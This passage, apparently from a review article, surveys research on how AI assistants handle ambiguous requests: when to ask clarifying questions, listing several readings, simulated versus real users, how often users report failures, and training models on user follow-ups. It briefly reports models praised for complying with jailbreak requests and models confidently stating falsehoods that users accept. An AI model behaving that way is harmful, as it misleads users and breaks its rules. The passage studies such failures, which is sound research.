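Take the request "Clean up this file" again, with the same 60% chance that the user wants the formatting tidied, 30% that they want duplicates removed and 10% that they want unused parts deleted. Suppose a wrong guess wastes five minutes of the user's time and a question takes half a minute. If the assistant tidies the formatting at once, it has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the user loses two minutes on average. If it asks "Formatting or duplicates?", the question takes half a minute, and there is a 10% chance that the user loses another five because they wanted something else. That averages one minute, so the question is worth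 asking. A vague question that reveals nothing would raise the average loss to two and a half minutes.

If the model were already 95% sure, guessing would waste only 15 seconds on average, less time than asking would take. But if a mistake deleted data that took an hour to restore, even a 5% risk would waste three minutes on average, and the model should ask. An agent about to delete files should therefore ask more readily than an assistant that only answers questions, which can often leave the user to correct a wrong guess.

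The training methods largely ignore these differences. Under Zhang and colleagues' tie rule, a question wins even if it helps only one more simulated user in a hundred, although the other 99 have to answer it too. CIGAsk applies the same 0.3 penalty whenever the model asks about a clear request, whatever is at stake. It also rewards asking about an ambiguous request even when the difference between the readings hardly matters.

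### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can also avoid guessing by answering each plausible reading of a request and letting the user choose. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to do this with a method called IntentRL. In one example, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model states each reading and writes a database query for it. The model can list up to five readings.

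The reward depends on whether the training data contain one correct answer or several:

reward for an ambiguous request = correct answers listed / all correct answers

reward for a clear request = correct answers listed / all answers listed

For the film request, listing one of the two valid queries earns 0.5 and listing both earns 1. Adding a third, mistaken query still earns 1, because this reward falls only when a valid query is missing. For a clear request, a correct answer earns 1 on its own but only 0.5 alongside a mistaken one. When answers can be partly correct, the method gives partial credit for matching words. Training requires only the sets of correct answers, not example questions or written interpretations.

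The table shows how often different models listed every correct answer to an ambiguous request.

| Model | Database requests | Questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with instructions to list readings | 3.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, with the same instructions (best result) | 18.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct answers | 58.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with IntentRL | 74.1% | 61.0% |

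The trained model also found every correct answer for 49.1% of requests from another database collection outside its training data. People checked 172 of its pairs of interpretations and answers, and judged that the interpretation fitted the answer in about 90% of them.

Its results on clear requests were more mixed. For clear questions about a text, the correct answer was on the list about 91% of the time, but only 41% of the listed answers were correct, the same as before training. The reward for leaving out mistaken readings seems to have had little effect on these questions, perhaps because the researchers showed the model three ambiguous examples for every clear one. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing extra readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable, but users still have to read the extra answers.

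IntentRL's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the expected answers, compared with 75.1 for an earlier system that asks clarifying questions. The two systems use different underlying models, so this doesn't settle whether listing possible answers works better than asking. Listing suits short answers, when users can easily recognise the one they want. It is less practical for long reports, and an agent can't carry out two conflicting instructions on the same file.

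### Users who are still making up their minds

CIGAsk's simulated user starts with a complete goal and only has to reveal it, whereas real users may work out what they want while answering. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studied this with people who had to define what they valued in student essays. Its system, AttriFy, turns descriptions such as "take a clear stance" into small programs that score essays. AttriFy asks further questions as long as a description allows many interpretations. The comparison system used an ordinary chat assistant that produced scoring programs at every step.

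Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and the ordinary assistant for 15 minutes each. Their ratings of effort and of how well they could express and clarify what they meant didn't differ significantly between the two systems. Twelve preferred AttriFy, 16 preferred the ordinary assistant, and four had no preference. Because the ordinary assistant also asked follow-up questions, the study compares two ways of holding a conversation and doesn't test whether asking questions is better than not asking them.

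Participants' comments help explain the lack of a clear winner. One participant said they looked for clarity in an essay, and AttriFy asked whether that was all. The participant wrote that this question "made me carefully search within me". Another complained that AttriFy got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or no loose ends, a question that didn't interest them at all.

The answers often made a description more open to interpretation. AttriFy uses a language model to estimate how widely the possible interpretations of a description differ. From one answer to the next, this estimate rose 85 times, fell 89 times and stayed the same 10 times. One participant began by asking for strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and the integration of findings. The description became more detailed, but each addition raised new questions about how to measure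 it.

CIGAsk's information reward requires a correct answer that exists before the conversation starts, so it wouldn't work for a user who is still deciding. A rough draft may help such a user more than another question, since it gives them something specific to react to.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models instructed to act as users, and their averages ranged from 309 to 2,102 words. They also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, was generally closer to real behaviour, though it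 averaged only 90 words.

Other comparisons also found that simulated users behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the user. The paper also reports that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents they test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

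This could lead a model to ask too rarely or too often. If a simulated user volunteers every detail, little is left to ask about, so the model may learn to ask too rarely. It may learn to ask too often if the simulated user always replies helpfully, because questions then seem more valuable than they are. CIGAsk's instructions to its simulator address the first problem but not the second. In the spreadsheet example, a useful reply to "Formatting or duplicates?" saves one and a half minutes on average, and the question takes half a minute. If only a third of users gave a useful reply and the rest gave none, the question would save no time overall.

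Li and colleagues found that the quality of the replies made a large difference. When they replaced GPT-4o with a small model whose replies matched the user's intent in only one of the eight cases they checked, the assistant asked clarifying questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. A somewhat larger model, which got all eight replies right, worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

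A trial with real people suggests that success with simulated users may not carry over to real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, keeping the rest of the training the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same underlying model, trained further on real users' messages. Judge models that knew the user's goal scored each conversation, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise these scores.

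Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. Then 283 people each used two of the assistants side by side to work on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

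Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant on an automatic test based on real conversations unless that model had been trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

The trial doesn't show how people would react to CIGAsk's questions, because Suh and colleagues rewarded good conversations in general. Zhang, Li, Acikgoz and their colleagues tested their question-asking models only with simulated users. The trial with real people may also have undervalued questions, because participants chose between two replies at every turn before seeing where either would lead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn not to ask questions from choices made this way.

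## What chat logs show about reported and unreported misunderstandings

Unlike the people in the trial by Suh and colleagues, who had to choose a reply at every turn, ordinary chatbot users react only if they feel like it, and many don't. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their chats. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were about writing and 7% about coding. Nobody asked these users to rate anything, so any feedback in the logs is unprompted.

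The models in WildChat are old, but there are few good datasets to replace it. A larger release runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that isn't real conversation.

### What users write after an answer

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sort users' reactions into five types. They counted each type by hand in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people compare chatbots. The invented examples below continue the case of the user who wrote "Clean up this file".

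| Type of feedback | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Make sure each person is listed only once" | 37 |
| Asking for something that was missing | "Which rows did you change?" | 24 |
| Objecting, with a correction | "No, I meant the duplicates" | 18 |
| Objecting, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one of these types of user reaction. The type doesn't always show why the user reacted that way. For instance, a user who objects and gives a correction may be correcting a wrong postcode rather than a misreading.

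In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta made a much larger count, using WildChat. They had GPT-4o sort the messages that users wrote after their first request. Of all user messages, 26.5% were retries of the same request with some feedback, 4.8% were repeats with nothing new, 1.25% were praise, and 40.4% were new requests. The remaining 27.1% opened a conversation, so they couldn't be reactions to an answer. Among the rest, 36% were retries with feedback and less than 2% were praise.

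The 26.5% includes users who refine a request or add a detail, perhaps because the first answer gave them a new idea, so it isn't a rate of misunderstanding. But the 40.4% probably includes some failed attempts, because GPT-4o had to count a substantially reworded request as a new one.

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. The share is this high partly because most users who got what they wanted, and most who gave up, had stopped writing by then. Those who remained were likely working on a piece of text that is hard to get right, which can make long conversations look worse than they are.

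Users rarely praise an answer because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, thanks get them nothing, while a correction may get them a better answer. When a model searched all of LMSYS-Chat-1M for feedback, it found about 15 times as many negative cases as positive ones. A missing "thank you" is therefore almost no evidence that an answer was bad.

### How reliably people and models recognise feedback

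These counts depend on recognising feedback correctly, which is hard. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 of them from WildChat. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 when they also had to name the type. This is respectable agreement, but careful readers still differ on many messages.

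GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. It did better on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, but still missed the feedback in 31% of them. This is a small model from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

The boundary between feedback and a new request matters even more than these errors. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, the second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 cases. Jin and colleagues found a retry or praise in only about 45% of all later messages. The sample of 34 is tiny, but chance alone can hardly explain the gap. Liu and colleagues seem to have treated many messages that GPT-4o would have called new requests as requests for something missing. Any single figure for how often users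 give feedback therefore depends on where the researchers draw that boundary.

Liu and colleagues also compared samples of 1,000 requests and found that those leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. When they read the requests, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper one. Many such requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. The problem looks smaller in WildChat, where the requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most specific on average.

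Someone who thanks a chatbot for instructions it should have withheld has presumably received the instructions they wanted. Such praise is therefore decent evidence that the model understood the request, but it is poor evidence that the model behaved well and may be bad to train on.

Fewer than 1% of the sampled WildChat answers were refusals, which users dislike even when the model has understood the request. Refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints must be about what the model wrote.

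### Failures that users don't mention

All of these counts start from what users wrote, so they leave out failures that nobody mentioned. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations, whether or not the user had reacted. They first removed sexual content, immediate refusals and jailbreak attempts.

The labelling had two stages. First, three AI models read each conversation and tagged its messages with signals from a list of 63, such as the user correcting the AI or the AI missing the user's intent. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of these tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown it.

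It found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 12% of these, the user reacted to the failure, for example by correcting the model, complaining or restating the request. In 79%, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In the other 9%, the user caught one failure and missed another.

Potts and Sudhof sort the unmentioned failures into eight patterns, and one conversation can show several of them. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing without having reached the goal. In the "confidence trap", the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

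The most important pattern here is the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that neither side notices. Suppose the user who wanted duplicates removed gets back a neatly formatted spreadsheet that still contains them. It looks clean, so they say nothing and send out the invitations, and forty households receive two. The model misunderstood the task from its first answer, but the only evidence in the log is the vague request and the wrong kind of tidying.

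Silent mismatches alone outnumbered all the conversations in which users plainly reacted to a failure. They were especially associated with creative writing, while openly reported failures were most associated with software development. This makes sense because a program that does the wrong thing often produces an error, but a poem written for the wrong occasion can still look fine.

### How far to trust the 79%

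Many of the unreported failures come from conversations in which the user sent only one message. These made up 63% of all conversations. Their logs could hardly contain a reaction to the answer, so almost any failure in them counts as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the share of failures without any overt sign fell to 50%.

The lower figure is the better estimate of how often people who keep talking leave a failure unmentioned. It shouldn't simply replace the higher one, though, since some people left after one answer because it was useless, and others may have started again elsewhere. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) treats restarting a conversation as a way of dealing with a misunderstanding, alongside rephrasing and direct correction. If the user restarts in a new chat, the old one shows no response to the failure.

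The AI annotators' judgments may also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on which conversations had failed when they read the same report (kappa 0.84), but less when they judged the conversations directly (0.62). Part of the improvement may come from sharing the report. They agreed less on the underlying tags, with a kappa of 0.55 for whether the AI had missed the user's intent and 0.20 for whether it had silently assumed something. The two models could also agree and both be wrong, since an outsider can rarely be certain what a user meant by a short request if the user never said.

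The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The broader finding is easier to believe because an older, much smaller count supports it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a set of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of user feedback.

### Newer models on the same requests

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made many mistakes that current models wouldn't. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 WildChat conversations with a single user message and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models.

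Judging by the tags, this progress was uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without clarifying the request in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original models, and made silent assumptions in 10.0%, down from 15.8%. But it delivered more than the user asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. Models that are much better at the work apparently still guess fairly often at what the user means.

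Nearly all the remaining failures were again invisible, and silent mismatches were still among the three most common patterns. The first result means very little, because nobody was there to read the newer models' answers and complain about them. The models were answering requests written two or three years earlier, so the test also can't capture how people's requests have changed since then. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have favoured it.

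The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would also have had to fail for the overall rate to reach 63%. That seems too high even for GPT-3.5, so the labels were probably stricter in one part of the study than in the other. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable because it applies the same procedure to the same requests.

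### What silence proves

Silence is evidence too, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers fail, that users report a fifth of the failures, and that they never complain about a good answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are good and draw no complaint. Of the 100 failures, users report 20 and say nothing about 80. There are then 980 silent conversations, and 80 of them contain a failure:

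P(failure, given silence) = 80 / (900 + 80) = 8.2%

Silence lowers the chance of failure only from 10% to 8.2%, which is hardly a clean bill of health. The result depends mainly on how often users report failures:

| Answers that fail | Failures that users report | Chance of failure after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 63% | 21% | 57% |

The last row uses Potts and Sudhof's counts, with mixed cases counted as reported. By those counts, more than half of the WildChat conversations without a complaint contained a failure. Their count and the 2019 count both suggest that a reporting rate of about a fifth is realistic.

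A complaint is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers fail, and users complain about 20 of the failures. If they also object to 2% of the 900 good answers, perhaps because they have changed their minds, that adds 18 complaints. A complaint then raises the estimated chance that an answer failed from 10% to 53%, while silence lowers it only to about 8%. A developer who treats every quiet conversation as a success gives silence as much weight as a complaint.

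How much a user's silence reveals also depends on how often that user corrects mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that some WildChat users gave little feedback of any kind, while others had clear and consistent habits. Silence is reassuring from someone who corrects nine out of ten mistakes, but uninformative from someone who never corrects any. With the second kind of user, a chatbot would need to check its interpretation another way, such as by stating it in the answer.

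Reported failures may also misrepresent how common each kind of failure is. Suppose half of the 100 failures are misreadings and half are poor work, and that users report only 10% of the misreadings, because those answers look plausible, but 30% of the poor work. The developer would receive 5 reports of misreadings and 15 of poor work, so misreadings would make up a quarter of the reports despite being half of the failures.

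### Developers object more often

Programmers who work with coding agents are much more likely to speak up. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, developers pushed back in about 46% of their messages and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

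The definition of pushback is broad enough to include changes of direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as well as corrections, refusals and reports that something doesn't work. A small model assigned the labels, which matched people's judgements of whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. The pushback figure is therefore only loosely comparable with the 26.5% of WildChat messages in which users retried with feedback, although both categories include changes of mind as well as misunderstandings.

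Tang and colleagues got much lower rates with a stricter method. They counted each breakdown once, however many messages it took to sort out, and a second check removed almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence. They found about one breakdown per 20 messages when developers ran agents from a command line, and one per eight when developers used them inside a code editor. About a quarter of the breakdowns were misreadings, which works out to roughly one reported misreading per 80 messages on the command line and one per 27 in the editor. Part of their data comes from the first release of SWE-chat, so the contrast with 46% comes more from what the researchers counted than from how the developers behaved.

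Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, searched 16,000 agent sessions for words that signal a correction. Such words appeared in 38.7% of the sessions with several user messages and in 2.0% of those with one. A session's only message comes before the agent has done any work to correct, so the 2.0% probably consists of false matches and complaints about earlier sessions. The sessions with several messages averaged almost 26, which gave people many chances to object. Half of the sessions came from a company's internal logs, which outsiders can't check.

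Developers probably object more because they can see more of the mistakes when they run the code and it crashes or shows the wrong page. In Baumann and colleagues' data, pushback reached 74% for work on user interfaces, where the result appears on the screen. Developers also have a reason to object, because the next step usually builds on the last one. Objecting also works better than waiting for the agent to notice. In the few breakdowns where Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases and noticed it unprompted in 3%.

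Sessions can succeed despite frequent correction. An AI judge gave 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. Many developers seem to steer an agent towards the result they want through a series of small objections.

More capable agents may need less correction. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a simulated user based on real coding sessions worked with different agents and made far fewer corrections to the more capable ones. Fewer corrections from real developers could mean that agents understood them better, or that the developers had tired of complaining or stopped checking. A simulated user doesn't tire, so a drop in its corrections is easier to interpret.

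The logs are incomplete even for these talkative users. Tang and colleagues can't count how often a developer quietly fixed the code by hand. SWE-chat receives a log only when the developer saves the resulting work to the project, so it may miss sessions that someone abandoned in frustration. Its recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

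## Training a model on what users say next

Users' corrections and complaints usually stop having any effect when a chat ends. Developers could train models on them. This would not require recruiting evaluators, and the feedback would come from the people who knew what they wanted.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The model may have interpreted the instruction as requiring only that its answer contain a yes or a no, or it may have understood the instruction and slipped into its usual style. Either way, the user's reply helps identify a better answer. Researchers have turned such replies into training data in at least four ways.

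| Method | What "I said YES or NO only" becomes |
|---|---|
| Read the reply as a verdict | A mark against "YES, water is wet." |
| Regenerate the answer | A new example in which the answer to the question is "YES" |
| Pair the answer with a rewrite | A preference pair in which "YES" beats "YES, water is wet." |
| Rescore the answer in hindsight | A separate score for each word of "YES, water is wet." |

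### Reading a reply as a verdict

A model can often detect that someone is annoyed even when it can't do what they want. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) based a training method called RESPECT on this idea in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They tested it with a game in which a person and a model see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one player might call a bat and another a spaceship. The person knows which three to five shapes are the targets and describes them in writing. The model selects and deselects shapes, and the person responds to what it did. They win if the model selects exactly the right shapes within 20 turns.

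The researchers first trained the model, IDEFICS2-8B, on only 25 games between people. After each round of games, the original version of IDEFICS2 read the conversations and, without knowing the targets, judged from the person's replies whether they approved of each action. "Good" and "yes" counted as positive, and so did moving on to the next shape. The researchers then retrained the player on these judgments and had it play with people again.

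The researchers tried six versions, combining two verdict schemes with three kinds of training. One scheme had positive and negative verdicts, and the other added neutral. The simplest kind of training taught the model to imitate the actions with positive verdicts and ignored the rest. Another was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a positive verdict, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for a negative one. The third was KTO, which resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each output instead of a pair of outputs to compare.

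The simplest version, which used two kinds of verdict and trained the model to imitate what was judged positively, did best. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, with a plateau along the way. Pairs of people won every game. To test whether players had become better at describing shapes to a model, the researchers brought back the original model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, so the players' practice can't explain the improvement.

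Learning from negative verdicts as well made the results worse. Ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, and a complaint about one selection gives little information about which of the others is right. The best version of RESPECT would therefore discard the complaint "I said YES or NO only" and learn the format only from other conversations, where the model happened to answer "YES" and the user seemed content.

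The game also suits the method unusually well. The researchers assigned the targets, so nobody changed their mind mid-game, and players could see at once whether the model had picked the right shape. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a similar approach with less straightforward users. A very small model shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model had classified as approved by the customers. The small model could also retry a purchase after a complaint and learn from the retry.

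In one experiment, three of the five copies of the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failures that ended with the customer politely giving up, in words like "thank you so much for trying". A later version first checked whether the reply was a clear verdict. Four of its five copies scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by training on the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, apparently because too few replies passed the stricter test. In another experiment, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, and 80% of the examples it trained on were failures they had thanked it for.

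Mistaking a few polite thank-yous for signs of success can evidently make a model much worse when it trains on very few examples. RESPECT learned from thousands of turns, and its players had little reason to be polite about a wrong shape.

### Regenerating the answer

Since users sometimes praise a model for breaking its rules, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints in the chat logs they studied. They expected the content of a complaint to be more useful than the fact that the user had complained. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the original answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. Then they trained a smaller model to produce that answer from the request alone. In the example, the smaller model would see "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and learn to answer "YES".

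But GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models in the logs, and it might have answered "YES" without the complaint. So the researchers also had it answer the same requests without seeing the old answer or the complaint. Any benefit from the complaint should appear as a difference between the two sets of answers.

They first had a reward model compare the answers to 1,000 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M that had led to complaints. The reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given both the request and the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given the request alone.

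The second figure makes sense if many complaints ask for something the request didn't mention. A reward model that isn't shown the complaint may then penalize the change as unnecessary or wrong. The 48% is more puzzling, because these answers should have had an advantage when the reward model was shown the complaint. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini stayed too close to the old answer, since models tend to reuse what is already in a conversation. The reward model may also have given more weight to general quality than to the complaint. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

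The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations from each source. The table gives the results for WildChat. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
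|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same kind of requests, answered with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| Verdicts only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Using the complaint clearly raised scores on the short questions and lowered them on the long ones. With the LMSYS data, it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Mistral's large gains over the untrained model come mostly from imitating GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison with answers written from scratch is very important.

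Liu and colleagues suggest that users mostly spell out what they want in WildBench requests, and that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model follow such requests less closely. This seems plausible. If someone asks for a short summary and then wants more detail on one point, the training example pairs the original request with a longer answer, so the model learns to give less weight to "short". The researchers didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to leave out complaints that go beyond the original request.

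### Pairing the answer with a rewrite

Jin and colleagues at Meta keep the original answer and use it as a bad example. Their method, RLHI, begins with the WildChat messages that GPT-4o had classified as retries with feedback. Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the answer to follow the user's feedback, and the researchers then use DPO to train the same model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

The researchers also have a model summarise each user's earlier messages in up to five points about how that user likes answers. This summary, called a persona, becomes part of the model's input. If someone regularly asks for one-word answers, their persona would mention this, so the model can learn to be brief with that person and not with everybody.

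Write π for the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ for its probability before training, both given the conversation and the persona. Training then maximises the average of

ln σ(β × [ln(π(rewrite) / π₀(rewrite)) − ln(π(original) / π₀(original))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model's preferences count. Suppose the untrained model gives the rewrite, "YES", 10% of the time and the original, "YES, water is wet.", 40% of the time. Before training changes these probabilities, the difference in square brackets is zero and σ is 50%. If training moves both probabilities to 20%, the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely. The difference is then ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39, and with β at 1, σ rises to 80%.

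Before training, the researchers filter the pairs. They discard a rewrite if a reward model given the persona scores it below the original. They also keep only pairs in which the original answer has a length of at least 1,878 and a score of at least −1, and the rewrite scores no more than 1 point above the original. They explain that short answers often come from unclear requests, and that large score differences often come from requests that allow several interpretations.

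These filters may remove many of the misunderstandings. "YES, water is wet." has 18 characters, so the example would never reach the training data. More importantly, if the model misinterpreted an ambiguous request, the corrected answer should be much better than the original, but the limit on the difference in score excludes such pairs. Those corrections could teach the model which interpretation people usually mean. The remaining examples are probably mostly decent answers that the user wanted to improve.

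Still, the method gained far less without the filters, only 2.5 points on real users' requests and 3.3 on standard tests. The next table shows the results with filtering. In the middle row, Llama wrote new answers without seeing the user's feedback or the original answer, much as GPT-4o-mini did in the control by Liu and colleagues.

| Training | Real users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
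|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The first column gives the percentage of cases in which OpenAI's o3, playing the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer. The feedback contributed 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on this measure, and hardly anything on the two standard tests. Adding the persona when the model answered raised the figure from 52.0 to 54.9. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch.

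Replacing ChatGPT's answers may also have weakened the effect of the feedback. The researchers didn't want to train Llama on them, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit the surrounding conversation. A complaint may therefore not match the answer before it. If ChatGPT had added "water is wet" but Llama answered "YES", the user's objection would make no sense.

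RLHI also raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but the users in this experiment were simulated. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, whose steps people had already marked as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first mistake with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Llama rewrote the solution and was trained on the original and the rewrite as a pair.

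The gain extended to science questions, which is encouraging. But real users rarely identify the first faulty step of a proof so reliably, and the paper reports no result for rewrites from scratch on these tests. The task in a maths problem is also usually clear, so a wrong solution more likely reflects a lack of skill than a misreading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether RLHI helps models understand requests.

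### Scoring each word in hindsight

A complaint about an answer usually concerns only part of it. In the example, "YES" was fine, and the mistake was to write more after it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is designed to find the faulty part without writing a new answer. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would do with extra information.

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The method has the model calculate these probabilities twice for the answer it has already given, once with the original request and once with the user's follow-up message added to the request as a hint. The score for each token is

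score = ln P(token, given the request, the follow-up and the answer so far) − ln P(token, given the request and the answer so far)

A positive score means that the follow-up makes the token more likely, and training then raises its probability. A negative score lowers it. Here is how the example might come out, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Score |
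|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 90% | 97% | +0.07 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 76% | −0.05 |
| is | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| wet | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The comma gets most of the penalty, because that is where the model continued instead of stopping. After "YES,", the answer has to continue, and "water" is still a sensible next word even for a model that has been shown the complaint. RESPECT would have given the whole answer one negative verdict, including the "YES".

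The score also follows from a more general aim, which is to make the model answer without the follow-up as it would have answered with it. Let p be the probability of a token without the follow-up and q its probability with it. A standard measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = Σ p × ln(p / q) = −Σ p × score

The sum covers every token that could come next, so the gap is the average score with its sign reversed. Suppose the model has written "YES" and can either add a comma or stop. Including the follow-up raises the probability of stopping from 40% to 97%, a score of +0.89, and lowers the probability of a comma from 60% to 3%, a score of −3.00. The gap is 0.6 × 3.00 − 0.4 × 0.89, or about 1.44. Training holds q fixed and changes p to shrink the gap, which makes the model more likely to stop.

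In practice, the method updates only the token the model wrote at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this gives the right update on average if the answers come from the model being trained. In their main experiments, the answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the method is only an approximation there.

### Gains, one decline and some irrelevant replies

For these experiments, the researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected because the users seemed to be giving feedback. The conversations yielded about 50,000 follow-up messages. The researchers also trained one model on a random sample of the same size from WildChat.

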